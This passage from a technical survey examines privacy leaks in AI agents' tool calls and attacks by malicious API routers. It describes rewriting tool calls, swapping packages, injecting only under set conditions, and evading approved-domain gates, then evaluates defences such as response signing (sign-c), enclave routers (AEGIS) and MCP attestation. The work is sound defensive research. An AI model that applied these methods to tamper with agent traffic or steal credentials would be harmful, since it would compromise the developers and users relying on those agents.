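| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

When an agent disclosed anything, it usually disclosed most of the profile, with an average of 3.25 of the four details. Under the strictest rule, all eight disclosures came from the three Claude models and none from the two DeepSeek models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall disclosure rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers counted 10 of its sessions as having no disclosure because their program found no readable arguments in the replies.

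It is unclear how much the memo contributed, because a sixth of the sessions had no memo and Dong and colleagues do not report disclosures by level of pressure. The 60 disclosures therefore mix details the attacker induced with details the agent would have sent anyway, and Li and Xu's measurements suggest the second group could be large. Dong and colleagues recorded the proposed calls without executing them, so no data reached an outside service.

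### Sending less

Instructing the agent to protect privacy is the easiest remedy, but it worked poorly in Li and Xu's test. Unnecessary details remained in 36 per cent of GPT-4o's calls and 76 per cent of Llama's. The newer models Fu and Fu tested followed such an instruction much better, with a silent disclosure rate of at most 8 per cent. But they completed fewer tasks, probably because they also withheld details the tools needed. Their average success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97 to 75 per cent.

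A program between the agent and the tool can be more selective. Fu and Fu's ArguShield checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it, then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. ArguShield cut silent disclosure to 9 per cent on ordinary tasks and 6 per cent on the stricter ones, and task success stayed at 97 per cent.

That success rate assumes a user who approves every request, and about a fifth of all values led to a request. When a simulated user refused every request, the agent still completed 93 per cent of the tasks, so it could have dropped many of those values without asking. Fu and Fu did not test real users, who may misunderstand the requests or tire of them. On ordinary tasks, ArguShield also let through 55 per cent of the least sensitive values it should have stopped, such as preferences and scheduling details. Each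 does little harm by itself, but an observer could combine them into a profile.

Dong and colleagues built a similar monitor that checks each value against its permitted purpose, recipient and field. It blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones, but they tested it only on replayed calls with complete records of where each value came from.

Li and Xu's ToolMinimize can rewrite a value instead of removing it, for example by replacing a street address with a city. The basic version adds about 2 milliseconds to a typical call, and an optional check by a language model adds about 800. In 20 test runs against simulated services, four failed because ToolMinimize had removed an address that the map service needed. ToolMinimize can remove only the details it detects, and its default detector found 43.5 per cent of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.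 It cut Li and Xu's privacy score by 81 to 92 per cent on live calls, but that score counts only the details it detected.

### Splitting, disguising or keeping the calls at home

A user could also spread calls over several services so that no single company sees them all. Duan and colleagues' figures suggest that this would help little within one task, since in a matched comparison an observer who saw the whole task scored only 3.1 percentage points higher than a single server. Keeping separate tasks unlinked might help more, because linking four tasks raised the score by 6.5 points. But services would then have to be prevented from recognising returning users, which is hard to combine with accounts and saved preferences. A gateway that carries all the calls could also link them. Duan and colleagues mention session isolation as a possible defence but did not test it.

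Yao and colleagues propose three other defences, also untested:

- A trusted third party could forward calls anonymously. The service would not know who was asking, but the third party might see everything.
- Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on encrypted arguments without reading them. It would hide the most revealing part of the calls, but it is usually far slower than ordinary computation, and each service would have to rebuild its tools to use it.
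- The agent could send decoys. Someone asking about HIV medication could also request a popular-science article on HIV, so that an observer might take them for a medical professional.

Decoys add calls, and extra calls can give information away. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save time by making calls early, when they may need the results later. In the paper's example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early, and the agent also searches for free apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. The agent never uses some of the results, but the providers have already received the requests.

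In 30 hand-written tasks, an attacking model identified the sensitive topic 44 per cent of the time when it saw only the calls the agent needed, and 97 per cent of the time when it also saw the speculative calls. Neither deleting records after the agent had chosen its plan nor limiting speculation to read-only tools made a difference.

Rewording the speculative requests in general terms made the topic harder to identify, as did answering them with a local substitute. In a further test of 30 tasks, the attacking model identified the topic in 25.6 per cent of runs with no protection, 3.3 per cent with rewording and none with local substitutes. Task success was between 78 and 80 per cent in all three cases. Local substitutes reduced the time saved by speculation, by about 2.7 percentage points in a workload where the saving had been 12.3 per cent.

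Local tools can replace only services whose data the user can store. The firm can keep its old invoices on its own computers, but a new invoice from Harlow Printing has to come from outside. If the firm installs someone else's tool to avoid sending data to a remote service, it has to trust the tool's code. That code could steal files and access keys, as the tools Hu and colleagues built did.

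## Routers between the agent and its model

A firm that runs all its tools on its own computers may still send all of its agent's work to another company, because the model usually runs elsewhere. Many developers connect to the model's provider through a router.

Each provider has its own interface, account and bill. A router replaces these with a single key and invoice, and can spread work over several models (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*). Routers include large cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, aggregators such as OpenRouter, and programs such as LiteLLM that a company installs on its own servers.

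Many buyers want a low price, or access from a country that a provider doesn't serve. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese developers, students and hobbyists buy access to Anthropic's models through resellers for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that resellers pool API keys, the passwords that identify a customer to a provider. They keep costs down by abusing free trials, relaying requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots or sometimes paying with stolen credit cards.

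### Reading and rewriting the conversation

To use a router, a developer changes the address where the agent software sends its requests. The software's TLS connection then ends at the router, so even a hostile router can read every request and reply without a forged certificate.

In the Harlow Printing errand, the invoice archive receives only the request for the March invoice, and the bank receives only the payment. A router sees both, because the agent software includes every tool return in its next request to the model. The router could change the account number in the invoice before it reaches the model, or in the payment call that the model sends back. If it changes only the payment call, the model has read the real invoice and issued a correct call, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not help. The model might notice the wrong number when the call reappears in the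 next request, but by then the bank would have made the payment.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) defines two main classes of attack by routers. In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call while keeping its format valid. In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords and keys from the traffic without changing it.

They also define two variants of payload injection that are harder to detect. Dependency-targeted injection replaces the name of a software package in an install command with that of a malicious package in the same public registry. The command still contacts a trusted website, so checking web addresses doesn't reveal the attack. In conditional delivery, the router injects nothing until some condition is met, such as a certain number of requests or the use of a particular tool.

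Requests often pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed account of the full paper, repeats that paper's example of a developer who buys from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four can read the conversation, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the rest of the chain.

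### Tests on 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage. The agent's tasks required running shell commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, altered files and unexpected programs. A separate agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package.

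Copying leaves no trace in the traffic, so the researchers planted credentials to detect it. They sent canary keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the routers, along with the private key to an Ethereum wallet that held a little cryptocurrency. A canary key is monitored and has no legitimate use, so any activity on it shows that someone has copied it.

| Result | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
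|---|---|---|
| Malicious code injected into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injection only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone later used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The researchers lost less than 50 dollars in the wallet theft. Of the two routers that injected code selectively, one did so only after it had handled 50 requests, so a developer who tested it with ten would have seen nothing wrong. The other injected code only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking a person, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so the count of nine is a minimum.

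The use of a planted AWS key does not prove that the router's operator stole it. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post on the study, points out that any router further along the chain, an automated scanner, or a compromised machine could have leaked the key, and it makes the same point about the Ethereum theft. But someone used each key after it passed through the router, so the customer's secrets were unsafe whoever was responsible.

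The paid sample is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer. If paid routers leaked planted keys as often as free ones, about 4 per cent of the time, a sample of 28 would still have a roughly 30 per cent chance of showing no leaks. Finding one injecting router in 28 is compatible with a true injection rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent.

The study also provides little evidence about large commercial routers. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. Liu and colleagues excluded enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. A well-known company has more to lose if customers catch it rewriting commands, but it has the same technical access as an anonymous seller.

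Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways. They sent each one questions in mathematics, science and geography and compared the answers with the advertised model's usual patterns. They also held 25-turn conversations to see whether early details were lost, and checked the bills. Some gateways had substituted another model without saying so, lost parts of the conversation or charged prices that differed from the published ones. The audit did not look for altered tool calls, but substitution can still weaken an agent's security, because a firm that chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection may be getting a less resistant one.

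### Honest routers with unsafe suppliers

A router with an honest operator can still expose its customers if it depends on a stolen key or a badly protected machine further along the chain. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this happens.

In the first, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens on GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone deeper in a chain had used the key. Crosley concludes that whoever holds a reused key can read the traffic behind it. Owning the key would not by itself let them rewrite tool calls, since the requests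 don't have to pass through their machine.

In the second experiment, the researchers ran their own decoy routers, with known weaknesses or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these may have been routine scanning, but some people built the decoys into working routes for other users' agents.

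The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens. The researchers saw 99 different credentials in that traffic, and 440 Codex sessions covering 398 projects or computers. They could have injected a command into any of the sessions. In 401 of them, the agent ran every command without human approval, a setting called YOLO mode, so a simple rewritten command would have run immediately. The users had probably never heard of the decoys, because they had configured only the first router in the chain.

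The 401 sessions make up 91 per cent of the total, but they come from people whose requests ended up on weakly protected relays, so Codex users in general may be more careful.

### Coding agents and rewritten calls

To test whether agents detect tampering, Liu and colleagues built a router that carried out all four attacks. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply had changed on the way. Every plain injection and 99.6 per cent of the package swaps arrived in a format the agent software accepted. These figures measure only whether the software accepted the format, and a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped the command.

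Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured whether the commands ran. They tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) on three real software repair tasks. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and used each once per task, for 1,200 runs per configuration. To separate the router's effect from the model's natural variation, they recorded the model's replies in advance and played them back with one change.

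A model's reply m has two parts, the explanation that a person can read and the tool calls that the software executes:

$$m = \langle m_{\text{text}}, m_{\text{calls}} \rangle$$

With a⁺ for the malicious call, the router altered the reply in one of four ways:

- In substitution, it discarded the reply and sent ⟨no text, a⁺⟩.
- In appending, it kept everything and added the call, sending ⟨m_text, m_calls + a⁺⟩. The explanation still described real work but did not mention the extra call.
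- In polishing, it inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
- In regeneration, it produced a new reply one token at a time, blending the probabilities the model gives with and without the attacker's material in its context.

Regeneration requires the model's next-token probabilities. An attacker can get these by running a copy of an open model, but a router for a closed commercial model would not normally have them in full. Most gray-box attackers therefore could not use regeneration.

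Fu and colleagues tested ten permission settings, and no agent blocked a malicious call in any of them. The most permissive settings approve everything, but the stricter ones failed too. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to only read files, but it enforces this limit by instructing the model, and the router added its call after the model had replied. Some other settings ask a model to review each action, but those review requests went through the same router.

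Fu and colleagues wanted to study automated execution, so they left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person repeatedly approves actions. The zero therefore applies to agents that work without a person checking each step. A person might catch a strange command, though polishing would give them a plausible reason for the command.

In a further test with four models behind Claude Code, an injected call had only a limited effect on whether the agent finished its task, so a user who judges the agent by its finished work would often see nothing wrong. The recorded replies may overstate how often this happens, because they gave the model no chance to flag an odd call in its own history.

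### Checks on the developer's side

Developers can add defences of their own without help from the model's provider. Liu and colleagues tested three:

- A policy gate checks commands against lists of approved web domains and software packages, and blocks those that fetch or install anything else.
- Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random arguments.
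- An append-only log stores the requests, the replies and the router's address in a record that nobody can later edit. It blocks nothing, but after an incident it can show which sessions passed through a bad router. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes.

Crosley gives the results from the full paper:

| Defence | Plain injection caught | Package swaps caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless calls flagged |
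|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

All the commands were synthetic. The gate's perfect score also depends on its list of packages, because a package swap still uses an approved domain. Crosley points out that the paper describes the gate in one place as checking only domains, and a gate built that way would probably miss package swaps.

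An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. They could host the malicious code on an approved domain, or place a script on the computer and later call it with a harmless-looking command. The first option is often easy because a developer's list of approved domains usually includes public code-hosting sites where anyone can publish.

If an agent makes 300 harmless calls a day, anomaly screening would wrongly flag about 20 of them. When the researchers tightened the threshold to flag only 1 per cent of harmless calls, the screening caught 43.5 per cent of plain injections and almost no package swaps.

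Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of approved domains and packages on Claude Code and found it much less effective. They also had a second model review each call before it ran. The table shows the percentage of malicious calls each check blocked.

| Check | Substitution | Appending | Polishing | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 34.9 | 44.1 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 39.8 |
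| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 39.1 |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |

The approved list probably did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests because the attacks were more varied. Liu and colleagues' samples fetched code from unlisted domains or installed unlisted packages, which is what their gate checks for. Of Fu and colleagues' 400 malicious calls, 123 created or edited a file, so they contained no command for the list to check. It is harder to explain why the list scored higher against appending than against substitution, since both used the same malicious calls.

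The reviewing models did better when the malicious call came without an explanation. Regeneration was hardly more effective than polishing, which suggests that an attacker gains little from the more demanding method. Reviewers also blocked harmless calls, which made up 41 to 53 per cent of the calls Kimi blocked and 9 to 14 per cent of those DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked.

Fu and colleagues connected the reviewing models directly to their providers, so the router could not alter the models' verdicts. Developers who use a router because they cannot reach a provider directly would need another trusted connection, or a reviewing model on their own computer, to get the same protection.

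An approved list works better when attackers cannot easily get onto it. The firm that owes money to Harlow Printing could list its suppliers' bank accounts and refuse to pay any others. A router that rewrote the account number could then only send the money to another supplier, which would rarely benefit the attacker. A list that includes a public code site does not offer this protection, because an attacker can open an account there within minutes.

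None of these checks prevents the router from copying data. If the agent's request contains a password, the router reads it before the model produces a reply to inspect. Developers can keep passwords out of the agent's context, but the router will still see the rest of the conversation. According to ChinaTalk, the logs that resellers collect may already be bought and sold.

### Gateways that attackers take over

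A company can avoid unknown resellers by running a router on its own servers. The router then holds the company's keys for every provider, which makes it an attractive target.

LiteLLM is the most widely used open-source router. Its packaged server image has more than 240 million downloads, though that count overstates the number of users. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fu and colleagues report that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

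Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks an installer into fetching an attacker's package instead of an internal one. Crosley traces it to a publishing credential stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. If Crosley is right, the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's real name, so a list of approved packages would not have blocked them.

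Ordinary software flaws can also expose the keys. On 1 October 2026, a database of Python security advisories added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of them public since June. The most serious for a gateway, CVE-2026-84377, let any authenticated user redirect a request to a server of their choice, and LiteLLM would send its own provider keys with the request. LiteLLM blocked some dangerous settings, but its list was incomplete and it did not check nested fields. The developers fixed the flaw in August. The advisory is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

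*InferD* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy system that imitates AI servers and records what real attackers send. A decoy posing as the LiteLLM gateway received requests that misused a feature for starting MCP tool servers. The requests tried to make the gateway run a program that would search several cloud companies' secret stores for passwords and keys.

The program would have used the gateway's ordinary reply to return what it found, so a monitor that checks only for new outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The requests came from three addresses, none in the networks of known research scanners, and a second version of the program appeared three days after the first. The decoy never ran the code, so the recordings show what the attackers intended but not whether the attack works on a real gateway. Three addresses are also too few to show how common such attacks are.

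An attacker can get the same access without breaking into a gateway by changing the model provider's address in an agent's settings. If a coding agent accepted that address from a file in a project folder, anyone who opened a stranger's project could send their traffic through the stranger's machine. Vaughan (2026), in *Router-Side Injection*, explains that Codex prevents this by accepting a new provider address only from the user's own settings. A malicious program with access to the user's files might still change those settings directly.

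## Signing or sealing the traffic between model and agent

Checking a tool call against an approved list or with a reviewing model can show whether the call looks dangerous, but not whether the agent's model issued it. If the model's provider signed each reply, the agent software could detect any change made on the way. Alternatively, the router could run in protected hardware that hides the traffic from the router's operator.

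### Nothing ties a tool call to the model

The researchers who designed sign-c, a signing scheme proposed in 2026, split a model's reply in two, much as Fu and colleagues did:

$$r = (x, c)$$

Here x is text for a person to read, and c holds the fields that the agent software acts on, namely the tool calls and a flag showing why the model stopped. In the Harlow Printing errand, x might be a sentence about paying the March invoice, while c is a call that sends 1,840 pounds to the account ending in 4471. The software executes c and ignores x. TLS lets the software verify that c came from the router, but nothing proves that the model sent the router the same c. The researchers call this the response-path integrity gap.

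Training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot close the gap, because the router replaces c after the model has written it. Suppose an attacker's plan takes m steps and would succeed with probability ρ if the agent software accepted every forged call. Suppose also that the software fails to parse each forged call with probability at most δ. Then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \geq \rho - m\delta$$

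A five-step plan with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01 would succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for the model's safety, so it holds even for a model that resists every prompt injection.

The researchers claim that roughly 88 per cent of mainstream agents use the vulnerable configuration, which they call "bring your own key" (BYOK). Users supply their own API key and can choose where the agent sends its requests. But the survey measured whether products support BYOK, not how many agents send their traffic through a router. It gave products full credit for supporting BYOK and half credit for partial support, and weighted them by popularity. Coding agents scored 64.1 per cent, while self-hosted platforms and development frameworks each scored 100 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is the average of these three scores.

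### Tampered code that passes its tests

To measure the damage, the researchers put five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, behind a router running new-api, one of the two templates behind most of the free routers that Liu and colleagues surveyed. In one test, agents fixed real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks. The router altered the fixes to introduce security flaws. Public tests checked whether each fix worked, and a hidden test checked for the flaw. Another test used programming problems from a collection called APPS, with 100 problems for each model. The results, in per cent, were:

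| Outcome | No attack | Prompt injection | Router rewrites c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django: passed the public tests | 58.1 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| Django: failed the hidden security test | 10.5 | 21.6 | 69.0 |
| APPS: passed the public tests | 65.4 | 50.6 | 62.4 |
| APPS: passing solutions that carried the weakness | 0 | 16.6 | 99.7 |

In the Django test, 69.0 per cent of fixes contained a flaw and 51.7 per cent passed the public tests, so between 20.7 and 51.7 per cent did both. These figures cover only the 12 of 18 bugs where the router could reliably force a flawed edit. The APPS result is clearer because it counts only solutions that passed, and nearly all of those carried the weakness. Across all APPS tasks, including those where the agent submitted nothing, the share was 72.6 per cent.

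In one Django case, the model's fix kept an existing safeguard that makes user-supplied text harmless before a web page displays it. The router removed the safeguard by changing one line. Claude Code applied the altered fix, which passed every unit test, and reported it as verified. The same thing happened with all five models.

The attack also worked outside programming. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates agents in ten roles, the router redirected the agent in 89.1 per cent of tasks. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6 per cent when the attacker's text was in the user's request and 28.1 per cent when it was in the output of the agent's tools. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, while rewriting the model's reply does not require this. They also registered the attacker's tool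 with the agent beforehand, which a router could not do on its own.

The choice of model still made a difference. The router succeeded in 61.9 per cent of ASB tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99.4 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5, an open model. This is consistent with the formula, which assumes that the attacker ignores the model's output throughout. In a longer task, the altered call comes back to the model in the next request, and a cautious model may object or stop. This may explain part of the difference, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

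Defences that inspect content missed most of the alterations. A filter for improbable text, set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unaltered replies, caught 30 per cent of the APPS alterations and 9 per cent of the Django ones. A prompt-injection classifier caught 2 per cent and 9 per cent respectively. The altered code was valid and plausible and contained no instructions to the model.

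CaMeL, a defence in which the model writes a restricted program instead of calling tools directly, did better at first. It cut the router's success rate on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.6 to 14.5 per cent. When the researchers adapted the router to alter the program, about half the attacks succeeded.

Polishing the accompanying text with the same model makes the edits harder to detect, but a statistical comparison with the model's normal output still flagged 54.2 per cent of the combinations of model and task set that the researchers tried. Polishing also takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles the token use on that turn and adds some delay. Customers could look for the extra tokens if they can see the provider's usage records, but a reseller's customers usually see only the reseller's bill.

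### Signing the part that the agent executes

The designers of sign-c put one program beside the agent and another at the provider's end of the connection. Each holds a private signing key that the router does not have. A turn then runs as follows:

1. The local program signs the agent's request q and sends it through the router.
2. The provider's program checks that signature and passes the request to the model.
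3. When the model replies, the provider's program reduces c to a standard form, κ(c), and signs it along with a few details about the turn.
4. The router forwards the reply and the signature.
5. The local program recomputes the standard form from what it received. It lets the agent act only if the result matches what the provider signed.

The signed record is

$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

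where s identifies the session, t is the turn number and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The session and turn numbers stop the router from replaying a genuine tool call from an earlier turn. The fingerprint of the request ties the reply to the question. If the router altered the request and forwarded the model's honest answer to the altered version, the fingerprints of the two requests should differ, and the local program should reject the reply.

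The standard form is necessary because honest routers reformat messages. A router might reverse the order of the amount and account number fields in a payment call. This changes the call's bytes but not its meaning, so a signature over the raw bytes would fail. The standard form keeps only what determines the agent's actions: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The signature therefore remains valid if a router reorders fields or adds spaces, but fails if the account number changes. When the researchers extended the signature to cover the accompanying prose, verification failed for every honestly reformatted reply.

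A dishonest router could remove the signature and make it look as if the provider does not sign. To prevent this, the local program needs a list, in advance, of which routes carry signatures, so that it can treat a missing signature as an attack. It can fetch this list and the provider's public key directly from the provider's website. If all traffic has to go through the router, the list and the key have to come with the local program. Customers who got that program from the router's operator would have no protection, because the operator could have supplied its own key.

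In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and none of 694 genuine AgentDojo replies. The true rate of false rejections could still be up to about 0.4 per cent, or roughly one a day for an agent that makes 300 calls a day. The tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on new-api. Routers also commonly reassemble replies from a stream and convert one provider's format to another's, and the tests covered neither.

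The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167 per cent of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to respond. When the router attacked, it achieved none of its goals, and the agents completed 80.9 per cent of their AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.2 per cent with no attacker and no defence.

The signature does not cover x. A router could therefore change the sentence a person reads before approving a payment without changing the payment itself. An agent that runs code from the body of the reply would need a broader standard form. The scheme also includes an encryption layer that hides the message body from the router and leaves only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. With that layer on, the router cannot read or alter x.

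### What providers would have to do

To adopt sign-c, a provider would have to create a key pair, sign each reply, and publish the public key and signing policy at a fixed address on its website. The researchers write that a single provider or user could adopt the scheme alone, but users gain nothing until their provider signs. The researchers ran the provider's side themselves in their experiments. Fu and colleagues also concluded from their router tests that coding agents need the provider's help to verify that a reply is intact.

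Some providers already sign part of their models' output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical measures for governing AI in use, Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks, and Google attaches a signature to Gemini 3's reasoning and function calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider recognise its own content when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot verify them. Even if the provider detected a forged payment call this way, it would do so only on the next turn, after the bank had received the call.

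*VeriRouter* (2026) proposes that providers publish keys and sign their responses. The router would also commit in advance to its rules for choosing a model and rewriting requests, then prove for each request, without revealing the rules, that it followed them. A customer could then detect the kind of silent model substitution that Lin and colleagues found in commercial gateways. The design assumes that providers do not collude with the router.

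### Routers that cannot read their own traffic

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed to work without the provider's help. Its router, AEGIS, opens messages only inside a hardware enclave, an isolated part of a computer that the machine's operating system cannot read or change. Accounts, billing and scheduling stay on the operator's ordinary server.

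An enclave protects customers only if they know what program runs inside it. The operator therefore publishes the program's source code and records each release in a public log that it cannot quietly edit. The customer, or a coding agent on the customer's behalf, reviews the code, builds the program from it and stores its measurement, a fingerprint of the finished program. Each session then runs as follows:

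1. A small program on the customer's computer connects to the enclave and sends it a fresh random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. It contains the measurement of the running program, the random number and a fingerprint of the certificate that secures this connection.
3. The customer's program compares all three with the values it expects. If any differs, it sends nothing.
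4. If they match, it sends the request. The enclave decrypts it and forwards it unchanged to the provider over a second encrypted connection.
5. The enclave passes the reply back unchanged and reports only usage figures, such as token counts and response time, to the operator's server.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate fingerprint prevents the operator from showing a genuine enclave's attestation while handling the connection on another machine. The operator can choose among approved providers by name, but the enclave holds their addresses, so the operator cannot send a readable copy elsewhere.

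Customers need to verify the enclave before sending data, because a later check can't undo the exposure of a password the router has already received. According to Xie and colleagues, the closest comparable open-source gateway lets customers verify the enclave's work only after they have sent their data. AEGIS also protects each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives, which helps with agents that start to act before a reply is complete. With sign-c, the local program has to hold back a tool call until it has the whole call and the signature.

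The AEGIS code that handles readable messages is only 851 lines long. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the comparable gateway has 10,434. To test whether such a small program is easy to audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it, one at a time. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. The researchers treat this only as a pilot. A programmer trying to hide a flaw would probably make it harder to find than these were.

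All four router attacks described by Liu and colleagues worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For a small request, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds. An ordinary router running the same forwarding code adds 3.7, so the protection accounts for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. The total rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, which could matter for an agent that sends many images. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds.

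These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The enclave's hardware has to be sound. Researchers have extracted secrets from other enclave designs by exploiting flaws in processors or watching how programs use memory, and Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks.
- The provider has to be honest, because it receives the full conversation in readable form.
- The review of the source code has to catch any deliberate leak.
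- The public certificate authorities must not issue a false certificate for the provider's website.

Even if all of this holds, the operator can still see the length of each request and reply, the timing of each piece, the customer's account, the chosen provider and the number of tokens. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages by working out the length of each token in a streamed reply. A router's operator is well placed to try this, since it sees every connection and can generate practice data with its own provider accounts. The enclave could pad messages to a uniform size, but AEGIS does not yet do this.

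AEGIS also gives only partial protection when requests pass through a chain of routers. Xie and colleagues tested it with OpenAI, Gemini and OpenRouter, and all 300 requests succeeded. But OpenRouter is itself a router, so AEGIS would send it the whole conversation. In the chain that ran from a Taobao reseller through an aggregator and OpenRouter, an enclave at the reseller would stop only the reseller from reading the conversation. Xie and colleagues suggest that each attested router could require an attestation from the next, but their prototype covers a single router.

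The two designs need help from different people and leave different things exposed:

| | sign-c | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | The model's provider | The router's operator |
| What the customer has to do | Install a local program with the right key | Install a local program and rely on a review of the router's code |
| What the operator can read | Everything with signatures alone; routing details, message sizes and timing with encryption | Message sizes, timing, account, provider and token counts |
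| What the operator can change unnoticed | The text x, with signatures alone | Nothing in the messages |
| Protection along a chain of routers | From the provider to the customer | Only at the router that runs the enclave |
| Median added time | 3.0 ms | 5.7 ms |

Either operator can still refuse to forward a message, but the customer would notice. The two times come from different set-ups, and the AEGIS figure includes ordinary forwarding.

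AEGIS would be easier to introduce, because one operator can install it without waiting for a provider. But an operator that profits from reading or altering traffic has no reason to install it. AEGIS would mainly suit honest operators that want to prove their honesty and customers who refuse to use any other kind of router. The enclave also forwards messages without converting them, so customers can no longer use one message format for every provider.

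### Signed tools

Sign-c and AEGIS secure only the connection between agent and model. The connection between agent and tool has a similar gap. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) points out that MCP itself cannot establish where a message came from or whether someone changed it on the way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that MCP has no built-in way to sign a tool's description or detect changes made after the user approved it.

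In some proposals, the provider signs a tool's description. In *ETDI* (2025), the signature also covers the tool's name, parameter schema, version and required permissions, and the client checks it before the model sees the tool. This stops an impostor from copying a trusted tool's identity, and a new description needs a new version and signature. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the agent's host software instead checks that the server has a signed clearance before connecting to it. The host allows only listed tools and records each decision in a tamper-evident log. After the connection opens, ordinary MCP messages pass as before.

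Neither check would catch the stealthy update that Shen and colleagues described, in which a server keeps its description and changes only its replies.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, propose AttestMCP, an extension in which a server presents a certificate listing its permitted functions and attaches an authentication code to every message. The code depends on the content and a secret key, so an outsider cannot change the message without detection. A timestamp and a number that the server uses only once prevent replay. If a client has seen valid credentials from a server and they later disappear, it raises a warning, which is similar to sign-c's protection against stripped signatures. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a first message and 2.4 for later ones.

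In tests with 847 attack scenarios on three older models, including GPT-4o, AttestMCP cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent, and the rate for manipulated tool returns from 52.1 to 14.2 per cent. Authentication cannot explain the whole reduction, because a compromised server with a valid key can also authenticate false replies. AttestMCP also labels text that comes from servers and prompts the user before data moves from one server to another.

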